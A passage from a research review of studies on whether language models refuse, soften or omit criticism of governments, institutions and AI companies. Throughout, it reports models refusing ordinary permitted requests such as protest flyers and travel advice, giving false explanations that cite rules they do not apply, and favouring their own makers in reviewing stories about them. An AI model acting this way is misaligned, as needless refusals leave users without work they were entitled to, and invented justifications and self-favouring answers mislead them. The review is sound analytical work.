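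If harmlessness training taught models to protect reputations, they should leave out accusations more often than compliments. The rates below pool the percentages that Noels and colleagues published for each region of the world, using only the English replies. Each rate is the share of people for whom the model left out at least one item that most other models included.

| Model | Left out an accusation | Left out praise |
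|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.0% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o | 10.1% | 8.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, default filters | 7.0% | 6.4% |
| Grok 1.5 | 6.1% | 5.2% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8.1% | 10.4% |
| DeepSeek V2.5 | 8.1% | 7.5% |
| Baidu's Ernie 4.0 | 18.1% | 22.3% |
| All 14 models | 8.8% | 9.6% |

On this measure, the models show no general tendency to shield people. They dropped accusations slightly less often than praise, though some individual models did the reverse. Most of the omissions look like ordinary incompleteness. Claude and Ernie, which had some of the highest omission rates, also wrote shorter answers than most, and the study doesn't control for length.

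The 80% threshold also limits the test to the most famous crimes, so it would miss a lesser-known offence that safety training had taught most models to leave out. The test covers individuals and grave crimes such as genocide, which are very different from a company's pollution fine. The models date from about 2024.

### Summaries that change the tone

Other studies checked summaries against the original text. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) had four models summarise 1,000 interviews from the American broadcasters NPR and CNN. A fifth model labelled each interview and summary as positive, neutral or negative. The four summarisers (GPT-3.5, two small Llama 3 models and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini) are very weak by current standards, so the results are mostly of historical interest.

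Between 8.9% and 13.1% of the summaries presented a negative interview as neutral, while between 7.3% and 8.6% presented a neutral interview as negative. Counting all shifts, GPT-3.5 made 14.2% of the interviews milder and 10.6% harsher. The other three models also made more interviews milder than harsher, by between 1 and 7 percentage points.

That lean may come from the mix of interviews rather than the models. If more of the interviews were negative than neutral, a model that made mistakes at random would soften more of them than it hardened. The same models also summarised 1,000 Amazon product reviews and toned down praise more often than complaints. GPT-3.5, for example, turned 7.4% of the reviews from positive to neutral and 3.9% from negative to neutral. This looks like a general drift towards neutral, which would weaken unsupported insults and court findings equally.

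Alessa and colleagues also found that summaries followed the beginning of a text more closely than the middle or the end. A model could therefore omit criticism even when it isn't being cautious. If an article about Tarrowby opens with its products and doesn't mention the fine until the twentieth paragraph, the model may drop the fine simply because it comes late. A test of omission should vary where the damaging fact appears in the document.

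*Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) measured how often one-sentence summaries of BBC articles slant the news, for instance by assigning blame or using loaded words. It compared 27 systems with human writers, using AI judges calibrated against expert labels. The larger models, including versions of GPT-4, Claude and Llama, often slanted a higher share of their summaries than the humans did. Slant was most common in political news, where the humans slanted about 53% of their summaries and nearly all the larger models exceeded that rate.

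The paper's measure records whether a slant is present but not whom it favours, so it can't show that models soften criticism. It does make it hard to believe that models are uniformly bland. One of the paper's examples even shows the opposite of softening. The human summary cites a study which found that sellers in South Africa had passed off donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages. The machine summary drops the specific finding and its source, and makes a vaguer, more excited charge of a "growing scandal" over meat products "that contain animals". This is close to the claim that models replace sourced criticism with unsupported criticism, but poor summarising explains it better than safety training does.

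### Scandals missing from descriptions of countries

*Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics* (Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that chatbots leave out documented wrongdoing. The study covered 30 subjects in 15 countries, such as corruption in Colombia and elections in Egypt. A local or subject expert wrote or checked a one-paragraph account of each subject. The free versions of eight chatbots then produced short descriptions of the same subjects during 2025, and a second group of experts scored these descriptions from 1 to 5 for neutrality, factual accuracy, balance and tone.

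The chatbots did well on neutrality, with country averages from 3.75 to 4.69. They did less well on balance, where Peru had the lowest average, 3.38. Topics involving corruption or past violence averaged 3.98 across all four measures, compared with 4.13 for health and welfare. That gap is small for a scale that depends on human judgement.

The experts' written comments are more informative than the scores. The chatbots described Romania's hospitals as underfunded and understaffed, but largely left out the hospital fires, infection scandals and corruption cases that dominate the news there. On Egypt, they explained that the presidency and the army control elections, but were less consistent in explaining how, for instance by imprisoning particular challengers. Accounts of the conflict in West Papua mentioned "long-standing tensions" but did not fully convey the many allegations of abuse by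 the security forces.

In each case, the models kept the general criticism but tended to omit the specific, checkable part. This is roughly the pattern of omission we would expect if the claim were true. Lack of space only partly explains it, because the experts were also limited to one paragraph and still included the names and events.

Dragomir and colleagues have a different explanation, that chatbots do best on subjects with plenty of well-indexed documentation in their training text. One of their results supports this. Several of the chatbots gave detailed accounts of how Egypt persecutes gay and transgender people, including police raids, online entrapment and forced medical examinations. International organisations have documented these abuses for decades. A model that had learned to avoid accusing governments should have been at least as vague about these abuses as about the elections.

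The prompts may also have encouraged vagueness, since they were short, neutral requests for brief descriptions. A user who asked directly about the hospital fires might well have got a full answer. The study also didn't test unsupported criticism, so it doesn't show whether the chatbots would have treated an insult any better.

### Asking for the worst institution

Evidence on unsupported opinion is much thinner. The most useful figures come from *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026), which put 60 questions to nine commercial models in August 2026. Each question asks the model to name the one real institution of a given type that most deserves a particular criticism, "in your opinion". One asks for the advertising agency that is "most complacent about problems it has known about for years", and another for the British funeral provider that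 is "least honest with bereaved families".

Jordan asked each model every question ten times, each in a fresh conversation. Two AI judges from other companies read each reply, and the reply counted as an answer only if both agreed that the model had complied.

| Model | Company | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 sol | OpenAI | 58.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | OpenAI | 46.0% |
| Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 29.8% |
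| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 29.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 24.7% |
| Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 20.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 14.2% |
| Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 6.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 3.7% |

These verdicts closely resemble the bare insult to Tarrowby (b). If models were lenient towards unsupported opinion, we would expect them to have given names freely, but most usually didn't.

But the table greatly overstates how often models refuse this kind of question. Jordan wanted questions that models tend to refuse, so he kept only those that Opus 5 had refused at least once in four attempts. Of 400 candidates, 116 qualified, and removing near-duplicates left 60. Most of the candidates came from methods designed to produce refusals, such as showing the question-writing model examples that Opus 5 had already refused. When that model worked only from a written description of the format,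 10 of its 100 questions qualified.

Those 100 questions give a better idea of Opus 5's normal behaviour than the 60 selected questions, which it failed to answer about 70% of the time. Even if it had refused all ten of the qualifying questions every time, its refusal rate over the whole hundred would have been only around 10%.

The selection's effect on the other models is less clear. Anthropic's models probably share many of Opus 5's habits, so their rates are likely inflated too. Google's and OpenAI's may be inflated less. The strict scoring lowers some of the figures, because every disagreement between the judges counted as a failure to answer. They disagreed on a quarter of Gemini 3 Flash's replies.

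The wording of the criticism seems to have made a difference. In one round of question-writing, Jordan tried each of 18 criticisms on ten types of institution. Opus 5 refused at least once on six of the ten questions about which institution was "least accountable when things go wrong", on one of the ten for "least honest with the people it serves", and on none for "least trustworthy overall", the vaguest criticism. This fits the worry that models accept vague criticism more readily than specific criticism, but ten questions per criticism are too few to be sure. "Most exploitative towards the people who depend on it" is a strong criticism, and it also drew no refusals.

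Jordan had two AI agents classify the reasons in the refusals. For 53 of the 60 questions, both agents attributed the refusal to a lack of knowledge, along the lines of "I would be guessing". They did not agree on a moral objection for any question. If the models really refused because the opinion was unsupported, a good source should make them more willing to criticise. If lack of knowledge is a polite excuse for a learned reluctance to accuse, adding a court judgment should make little difference. Repeating the questions with evidence attached would be an easy way to find out, but nobody appears to have done so.

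The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports that models also often refused to give an opinion on whether people should support or protest against a government or leader. It found no significant difference in refusals between repressive and permissive countries.

### Setting the two results side by side

GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini allow a fairly close comparison. Jordan used the version of GPT-5 mini dated 7 August 2025, the day OpenAI released GPT-5. In AI Watchman's tests, GPT-5 copied out 98.8% of the Wikipedia pages, or at least didn't openly refuse to. GPT-5 mini gave its opinion in 46% of Jordan's conversations. If we take these results at face value, the two closely related models were far more cautious about unsupported opinion than about documented text.

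Differences in selection account for an unknown part of that gap. AI Watchman used every relevant page it found, while Jordan discarded the questions that caused no trouble. If GPT-5 mini had refused ordinary questions about as rarely as Opus 5 seems to have, a gap of more than 50 points would shrink to 10 or less.

The Wikipedia figure has the opposite problem, because most of the pages contain no serious accusations. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of the pages, or 156, contain serious accusations against named people or institutions. If all 37 of GPT-5's refusals were on those pages, it would have refused 24% of the documented accusations, even though its overall refusal rate was 1.2%. Some of its refusals were on other pages, such as the one about ethnic stereotypes, so 24% is too high for this example. But the refusal rate for accusations could easily be several times the average.

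After both corrections, the rate for documented accusations could be above or below the rate for unsupported opinions.

The tasks also differ. AI Watchman asked models to copy someone else's words, while Jordan asked them to choose a target and condemn it in their own voice. A model that has learned political neutrality should refuse the second request more often, whatever evidence it has. The form of a request can have a large effect on refusals. In *DeflectBench* (Kanke, 2026), which covers 23,990 replies from four models to requests for fallacious arguments, refusal rates varied by only 11 points across the 80 claims under discussion, but changing the form of the request moved a model's refusal rate by nearly 100 points. The difference in task alone could therefore explain even a large gap between copying and giving an opinion.

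The targets also differ. Jordan's questions are about types of institution, such as airlines and funeral providers, and the model picks a specific one. The Wikipedia pages cover topics ranging from police dramas to the persecution of the Uyghurs.

Even so, the evidence is enough to reject the claim that models readily insult institutions but avoid documented criticism of them. The models reproduced nearly all the documented text, and on Jordan's questions even GPT-5.6 sol, the most willing of the nine models, held back about four times in ten. A model could still be warier of a cited fine than of an insult when the company and task are the same. These studies would not have detected that difference.

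The studies provide even less evidence on the other two parts of the claim. None compares a model before and after harmlessness training, or compares how models handle criticism of powerful and obscure institutions for the same offence.

### The search for a matched test

No published study appears to have given models the same criticism with and without a source. A few come near it from one side.

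The defamation scenarios in *SafePyramid* would be a good starting point for testing this. They include the corporate disclosure, the exposé based on anonymous tips, and a harsh restaurant review based on genuine but unverifiable experiences. But the scenarios also differ in target, genre and seriousness, so if models treated them differently, that wouldn't show that sourcing was the reason.

*Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on an open model, describes a test of unsupported allegations. The developers asked the model questions about real private individuals that presupposed an invented lawsuit. The model almost always rejected the premise, except in a language with little available training text. Rejection is the right response to an allegation like (c), and the result suggests that models can be suitably strict about unsupported claims. The developers did not also ask about real lawsuits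 with the court records in the prompt, so the test does not show whether models are any less strict when the claim is true.

Either of the larger studies could become a matched test with modest changes. AI Watchman could send each accusatory page twice, once unchanged and once with a line citing Wikipedia as the source and listing the references. To adapt Jordan's questions, a tester could name one funeral provider, ask the model to help write a critical paragraph about it, and attach a regulator's ruling to half of the prompts. The tester should avoid questions that any model has already refused, and would have to check the paragraphs for omissions.

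## Are models more reluctant to criticise some governments than others?

Models are far more reluctant to criticise some governments than others. Several models that readily write protest flyers against Donald Trump or King Charles usually refuse to write them against Xi Jinping or the King of Thailand. The refusals correlate mostly with how harshly a country treats its critics rather than with power, since two of these models also refused every flyer against the King of Cambodia. American models also object far more to organising people than to writing criticism.

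These tests compare how models treat different targets, so they help assess the second part of the claim, that the gap is wider for powerful institutions. They help less with the first part because the researchers didn't include evidence like the judgment against Tarrowby.

### Flyers and limericks about ten governments

The most direct comparison comes from the Oversight Board, a group of independent experts who review Meta's decisions about what people may post. Meta funds the Board through a trust and made one of the tested models, but the Board reports that Meta had no role in the research.

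In March 2026 the researchers put seven requests to ten models from six companies. Two were for criticism of a leader or institution, one as a protest flyer and the other as a satirical limerick. Three were for a yes-or-no opinion on whether the leader or institution had done a good job, deserved the user's support, or had given people good reasons to protest. The last two were for an argument justifying violence against the leader or institution and a limerick depicting or endorsing such violence.

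The targets came from ten places, five of which actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey). The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) have no such laws or hardly ever enforce them. In each place the researchers asked about the top office, a named leader, a ruling institution and the government in general. They repeated every prompt five times and collected 13,524 replies. All the prompts were in English and came from Australia. The researchers turned off the cloud providers' optional content filters, so most of the refusals probably came from the models themselves.

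The models refused 14% of the requests for flyers and limericks about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. After adjusting for differences between models, places and targets, the odds of a refusal were about 8.6 times higher for the restrictive places. This estimate is rough because it is based on only ten places, and the true figure could plausibly be between 2.8 and 27.

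The other requests showed no such gap. The models refused 41% of requests for opinions in both groups, and they refused 94% of requests involving violence for permissive places and 92% for restrictive ones.

The averages hide large differences between models. The Board's text gives rates for eight of the ten on flyers and limericks:

| Model | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
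| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

GPT-5.2 refused nearly a quarter of the requests, but treated those about permissive and restrictive places almost identically. Llama 4 Maverick refused none of the requests about permissive places and almost a third of those about restrictive ones. A user who tested both models only on British politics would wrongly conclude that Llama was the better choice for criticising any government.

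Taiwan doesn't fit the pattern. It has strong protections for free speech, but averaging the Board's figures across the ten models gives a refusal rate of 23.5%, against about 11% for the other four permissive places. The difference was largest for Anthropic's models. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan and 7.5% of those about the other four. For Claude Opus 4 the figures were 82.5% and 47.5%. (The Board's table of Taiwan rates seems to have its Gemini and DeepSeek labels swapped, and the two GPT labels as well, because the rates otherwise contradict the text. The Claude figures and the averages are unaffected.)

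The models may refuse these requests because they have learned that Taiwan is a controversial subject, whichever side the user takes. It is hard to see whom the refusals would please, since China's censors would be unlikely to object to a flyer attacking Taiwan's government.

### Policies that apply to some leaders only

Models often justified a refusal with a general rule that they did not apply to other leaders. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to write four of five flyers against President Erdogan of Turkey, in one case citing a rule that "applies to any political figure, regardless of country". But it wrote all five flyers against Trump, all five against King Charles and four of five against Gabriel Boric, then president of Chile. It refused every flyer against Xi, the Saudi crown prince and the King of Thailand.

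Gemini 3 Pro told users that it didn't produce flyers attacking world leaders, yet it wrote every flyer requested against Trump, Charles, Boric, Erdogan and the leaders of Japan and Taiwan. The Oversight Board found no sign that such rules existed. A false explanation is itself harmful, because users who are told that the model never criticises heads of state have no reason to suspect that it makes exceptions.

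These results count against the idea that models protect the powerful. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick refused all five flyers against King Sihamoni of Cambodia but none against President Trump, whom they would have protected most if they favoured the powerful. King Charles is the fairer comparison with Sihamoni, since both are constitutional monarchs with little political power, and the two models wrote every flyer against Charles.

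### What the Board's figures leave open

None of the prompts supplied a documented fact. A model asked for a flyer against the Saudi government had to choose the accusations itself, so a refusal could partly reflect reluctance to make accusations without a source. The researchers could check this by adding a United Nations finding to half of the prompts.

The Board also defined refusal broadly. It counted neutral or flattering flyers as refusals, which sensibly catches replies that pretend to comply. For the opinion questions, it also counted answers that gave both sides equal weight without choosing yes or no. The 41% therefore mixes real refusals with the balanced answers that political-neutrality training should produce. That training should also make models treat every country alike, which fits the lack of a gap.

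The comparison of 14% and 34% rests on only two prompts. The flyer prompt began "There is a protest in", followed by the country, while the limerick prompt mentioned no protest. The models refused flyers more often than limericks in both groups of countries, except for the two models that refused neither and DeepSeek-R1, which refused limericks slightly more often in the permissive places. The mention of a protest may therefore have caused many of the refusals. But the models may also have refused limericks less often because limericks are jokes.

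### Criticism without organising

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, separated criticism from organising in a controlled experiment. They wrote 216 political requests on 18 topics, such as the minimum wage and rules for online speech. In each, an ordinary citizen wanted help with something lawful and peaceful. Half the requests were for help organising other people, such as through a petition, strike or boycott, and half were for research or writing that one person could do alone. Half supported the government's position and half opposed it.

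Each request also came in three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy or invented cities, with only the names of the cities and the government changed. Testing the claim requires the same kind of matched comparison, but with the source varied instead of the country.

| Developer of the models | China | Foreign democracy | Invented cities | Organising | Solo work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 15.0% | 0.5% |
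| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% | 59.7% | 32.6% |
| Two small open models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% | 48.6% | 5.6% |

The first three columns of figures show the refusal rate for each setting, and the last two show it for each kind of help. The American models were GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, most of which are newer than the models the Board tested.

The American models refused almost nothing except requests to organise people in China. The published averages imply that they refused roughly 45% of those requests and less than 2% of the requests for solo work about China. Half of the requests for solo work opposed the Chinese government's position, and the models helped with nearly all of those.

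That result is the most useful one here for judging the claim, because help with one person's research and writing is close to what a journalist or critic would ask for. A model that had learned to protect the Chinese government's reputation should have refused some of these requests. But Liu and colleagues counted only open refusals, so the models may have written softer criticism of China than of France.

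The user's side did affect how often the American models refused once other people were involved. When users wanted help organising people rather than acting alone, refusals rose by about 7 points if the user supported the government and about 22 points if the user opposed it. The larger increase could reflect deference to the government, but it could also reflect concern for safety, since attending an opposition rally in China is much more dangerous than attending a pro-government one.

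Every foreign country in the experiment was a democracy, so the experiment can't show whether the models single out China or would treat any repressive state the same way. The Board's results for Thailand and Saudi Arabia suggest the latter.

### Concern for protesters

A model that has learned to avoid physical harm might hesitate to help with a protest where the police arrest or shoot protesters. This would explain why the American models refused to organise but agreed to write, and why the Board's models refused more flyers than limericks.

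The opinion questions offer some support. When models told the Board's researchers that there were no good reasons to protest against a restrictive government, 57% of their explanations mentioned "risk" (133 of 232), compared with 12% for permissive governments (18 of 145). The difference is large, but many of these explanations come from the models' written reasoning, which is no more reliable than the reasons they give users.

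Llama 4 Maverick is the clearest case. Whenever it gave an opinion on supporting a restrictive government, it said no, nearly always citing human rights. Yet it told users there were no good reasons to protest against leaders such as Xi and Erdogan. The first answer is inconsistent with a bias in favour of these governments, so the second could instead reflect caution about the user's safety.

If this explanation is right, harmlessness training may well cause the refusals, but by making models cautious about violence rather than defamation. That caution is also misplaced, because the Board's prompts came from Australia, where someone could safely hand out a flyer about Saudi Arabia, and none of them said that the user planned to join a protest abroad. It would have been more sensible to write the flyer and mention the danger to anyone carrying it in Riyadh.

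Concern for protesters doesn't fully explain why models treat governments differently. Taiwan's police are not known for attacking peaceful crowds. Turkey's courts punish people who insult the president, but Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick still wrote every flyer against Erdogan.

### Laws against insulting rulers

Some refusals cited the law. Gemini 3 Pro refused to write a flyer against the King of Thailand, replying that it could not produce content that "violates lèse-majesté laws", which make it a crime to insult a monarch. It mentioned such laws in its reasoning for almost every request about the Thai and Cambodian monarchs. Llama 4 Maverick warned that criticism of Chinese leaders could be illegal in China.

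The models were extending both laws to a user in Australia, to whom neither applied. They could have learned to do this without instruction from their developers. English-language articles about the Thai king often mention people who went to prison for insulting him, and a model trained on those articles may associate criticism of the king with crime. The developers' terms of use might also contribute, since several require customers to obey local law.

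The Board put Turkey in the restrictive group because, like Thailand, it enforces laws against criticising the authorities. If models had learned a general rule about such laws, they should have protected Erdogan as much as the Thai king, but they did not. Gemini and Llama protected kings much more consistently than presidents, with Xi as the main exception. This suggests that they respond to the reputation of particular laws.

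Laws in democracies could also make models cautious. The Future of Free Speech, a group that campaigns for free expression, argues that the European Union's AI Act and Digital Services Act encourage developers to restrict lawful political content to avoid penalties. This may explain general caution, but it explains the gap between countries less well, because a developer worried about European penalties has no obvious reason to protect the King of Cambodia more than the King of England.

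### What China requires of its developers

State requirements are the best explanation for this reluctance in models built in China. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes rules that took effect in August 2023 and forbid AI services from producing content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Developers must pass a security assessment before releasing a service that could shape public opinion. The internet regulator audits how models answer politically sensitive questions, and it can fine or shut down companies that don't comply.

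Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics. The questions covered events censored on social media, subjects of Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages blocked in China. Much of this material concerns documented wrongdoing, so the questions come closer to testing sourced criticism than the Board's flyers do, although the prompts contained no documents.

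When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 2.8%. Most of the models date from 2023, but DeepSeek and GPT-4o were more recent, and the gap between their refusal rates was as wide as the gap between any other Chinese model and the American models, except for BaiChuan.

The Chinese models also gave some false or incomplete answers. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Another answered a question about internet censorship without mentioning the system that blocks foreign websites. DeepSeek missed the key facts completely in about 22% of its answers, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. Some of these errors probably come from gaps in the models' knowledge.

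Pan and Xu checked whether something other than regulation could explain the difference. If it came from Chinese training text, asking in English should have removed most of it. Refusals did fall in English, but by much less than the gap between Chinese and American models. If the Chinese models were just weaker or more cautious overall, they should also have refused more ordinary questions, but the gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics. ChatGLM, the least restrictive of the four, was released before the rules took effect, but it also came from a university group, which Pan and Xu accept as another possible reason it was less restrictive.

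This evidence is observational and doesn't show how the companies complied. China's regulator reported that some firms had improved their systems for blocking sensitive content, so filters outside the models, rather than harmlessness training, may have caused some of the refusals.

The same filters may explain some odd refusals. Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, and it refused, possibly because a nearby slogan praises Mao Zedong.

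In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the Chinese models refused 54% of requests to organise people in support of the government's position, so they were not merely protecting the government from criticism. Requests to organise apolitical activities, such as a charity event, raised the refusal rate by only 8 percentage points, compared with 27 for political activities. This resembles human censorship in China, where earlier research found that censors often tolerate complaints but suppress posts that could bring people together.

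The models were less selective than those censors, also refusing an average of 42% of the solo requests that opposed the government's position across all three settings. They did so despite being able to tell solo criticism from attempts to organise people. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify the requests instead of fulfilling them, the three that always cooperated correctly labelled 95% of the solo criticism as not organising anyone. Developers may prefer to block too much because the regulator punishes them only for blocking too little, but general safety training could have the same effect.

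The language of the request affected how the Chinese models showed caution. In English, they nearly always either helped or refused outright. In Chinese, they deflected in 23% of their political answers, for instance by sending the user to official channels, compared with 2% in English.

Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 3 Pro refused as many requests for flyers and limericks about restrictive places as DeepSeek-R1 did. No Chinese regulator approved these American models, so state requirements can't explain their refusals. The companies' models differed more clearly on the opinion questions. DeepSeek-V3 gave a favourable answer about China's leaders and institutions in all 60 of its replies, while Grok 4 Fast did so in 2% of its 60.

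### State media in the training text

A government can also influence a foreign company's model without regulating it, by publishing large amounts of its own text online. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched a large public collection of training text for articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found close matches in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64% of the Chinese-language part of the collection and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share with close matches ranged from 3% to 24%.

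Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest had spread to other parts of the web, so a developer who removed official sites from the data would miss them.

Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model's answers by further pretraining Llama 2 13B, an open model with little Chinese in its original data, on different sets of Chinese documents. They then gave each version the same standard instruction training in English. Training on only 6,400 scripted articles made the model's answers in Chinese more favourable to the government than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons. Ordinary Chinese web text had a weaker effect. A version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered "Is China an autocracy?" by calling China a democratic country, while the original model and the version trained on web text called it autocratic.

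Unlike the refusal studies, this experiment isolates a cause. The instruction training was the same throughout, so the cause is pretraining. A model can therefore become more favourable to a powerful government for reasons other than harmlessness training, and the third part of the claim has to allow for this.

Commercial models behave as this would predict. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions asked in Chinese and in English, without knowing which was which. They chose the Chinese answer as more favourable to China 75% of the time, compared with close to 50% on questions about other subjects. Using an AI judge, the researchers found an even stronger tendency in GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus.

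They then tested 37 countries whose main language has few speakers elsewhere. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English. This is only a correlation, and unfree countries differ from free ones in many other ways. The *Cross-National Audit* on the project's website reports the same pattern for newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

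The new version leaves out every question that a model refused in either language. This has little effect on the results for GPT-5.5, which refused 2.5% of the questions, but DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6%, so its results probably leave out many of the most sensitive ones.

Training text explains hedging and omission better than it explains refusal. This explanation also suggests that the Board's English prompts missed part of the problem. A Thai user who asks in Thai may get an answer that complies with the request but treats the government more gently than an answer in English would.

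### Do models favour their own country's leaders?

Models may favour their home countries less than the results for China might suggest. In *Do language models favor their home countries?*, Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek, GPT-4o mini, Grok and the French model Mistral rate six world leaders on a five-point scale. DeepSeek rated Xi higher than the other models did, and higher still in Chinese. But it rated France's president, Emmanuel Macron, above Xi, and put Xi slightly below neutral on human rights. Mistral did not rate Macron higher than the other models did.

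Chang and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek picked up Western views from its training text and that its developer's restrictions only partly offset them. DeepSeek's written reasoning contains hints of such restrictions. When the model rated Xi, its reasoning regularly mentioned the need to avoid sensitive topics such as Taiwan and Xinjiang, and its answer then left those topics out.

Their study also found that GPT-4o mini was much less likely to agree with false attacks on leaders than with false praise of them. Rejecting false attacks is right, but if accuracy alone determined the model's answers, it would reject false praise just as often. The imbalance is consistent with harmlessness training that focuses on damaging statements. However, this result covers only false claims, and a model that rejects false attacks may still accept true ones.

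A developer's location affects its training data, the languages it supports and its moderation rules all at once, as *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out. Comparing models from different countries therefore can't show which of these matters most.

### Telling censorship from safety

In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, researchers tried to distinguish political censorship from ordinary safety refusals. They collected 3,600 politically sensitive prompts. Half came from tweets that the platform had removed or that governments had asked it to hide. The other half came from prompts about subjects that China censors, rewritten to fit six countries. Many of the prompts were harmful or inflammatory, so a refusal might have been justified.

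They then replaced each prompt with a harmless question, "Can you answer questions about" followed by the topics. If a model refused even that, they called the refusal censorship, because the model was avoiding the subject rather than a harmful request.

Most refusals disappeared. GPT-4o's refusal rate fell from 37.4% to 7.0%, and Llama 3.3 70B's from 32.5% to 0.9%. The rate for a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output fell less, from 25.8% to 11.8%. So the models had generally refused because of what the prompts asked for, not because of the political subject.

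The paper also accuses the small model Llama 3.1 8B of active censorship because it still refused 26.7% of the harmless questions, excluding those that got irrelevant or nonsensical replies. Such replies made up 87% of the total, so the model refused only about 3.5% of all the harmless questions, which is weak support for such a serious charge.

A model could also agree to discuss corruption in Russia and then hedge every answer, so the test can detect only the crudest censorship.

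In the paper, the models refused prompts about China and Russia most often and prompts about the United States and France least often, yet the researchers conclude that refusals do not differ across countries. They seem to mean that a model that refuses often for one country usually refuses often for the others. That can be true even if every model refuses somewhat more often for China, so the conclusion conflicts less with the Board's results than it first seems to.

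### How easily developers can change the rates

SpeechMap, a volunteer project, tests whether models help with controversial speech. When xAI released Grok 4 Fast, its two versions scored about 78%, while the company's models usually score above 90%. After SpeechMap published these results, xAI changed the model's system prompt, the standing instructions a company adds to every conversation, and asked for another test. The two versions then scored 94.1% and 97.9%.

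So xAI removed most of the refusals by changing the model's instructions, without retraining it. The old instructions may have caused the refusals, or the new ones may have overridden a tendency the model learned in training. Either way, testers need to know a finished product's instructions before attributing its refusals to training.

SpeechMap also ranks developers by their recent models. In the same update, xAI came first, Mistral second and Google seventh of 19, while OpenAI was sixteenth and Anthropic eighteenth. The prompts cover many kinds of controversial speech, so the ranking doesn't measure willingness to criticise governments. But it shows that companies in the same country, under the same laws, make very different choices.

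Models from a single company can differ just as much. In the Oversight Board's test, Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused 30% of the requests for flyers and limericks about restrictive places, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. Both models are subject to the same foreign laws, and Google probably trained them on much of the same text, so the gap must come from some other difference in how it trained or configured them. Gemini 3 Flash's results also show that Google can build a model that doesn't refuse these requests.

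## Do models shield companies, including the ones that made them?

Researchers have tested how models handle criticism of companies far less than criticism of governments. No published audit appears to have asked several models about a set of corporate convictions, regulatory findings or settlements and recorded what they refused, softened or left out. Jordan asked about airlines and funeral providers, but only for unsupported opinions. Most other studies are about AI companies, because a chatbot has an obvious conflict of interest when a user asks about its maker.

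A chatbot may give a vague answer about a company's fine because it is cautious about accusing anyone, because it favours the company that built it, or because someone instructed it not to discuss the fine. A user would see the same answer in each case. The claim about harmlessness training predicts general caution, so evidence of favouritism or of such an instruction supports the claim only if safety training was responsible.

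### Bad news about AI companies

Finke and Casper's *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) comes closest to an audit of corporate misconduct. They collected 206 negative stories about seven AI companies, mostly from the New York Times and Hacker News, a site where people in technology share links. The stories vary widely in seriousness. One reports an allegation that DeepSeek improperly harvested OpenAI's data, and another describes a customer's month-long wait for help with an Anthropic bill.

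Finke and Casper then asked 21 models, three from each company, to discuss the stories. They used 25 prompts, ranging from a plain request for a summary to a question about whether to boycott the company. All but one included the full article. AI judges scored each reply from 1 to 5 on its substance, tone and completeness, with higher scores for replies kinder to the company. Finke and Casper registered their hypotheses and methods before running the test.

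Raw scores would be misleading, because some stories are more damning than others and some models are kinder to everyone. The study therefore uses a difference-in-differences. In an invented example, Grok scores 3.4 on stories about xAI, where other companies' models score 2.9, so Grok is 0.5 points kinder. On stories about other companies, Grok scores 2.9 and the other models 3.0, so it is 0.1 points harsher. The difference is 0.6 points. Dividing by 4, the distance from one end of the scale to the other, gives a partiality of 0.15. These are the real results:

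| Company | Partiality | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

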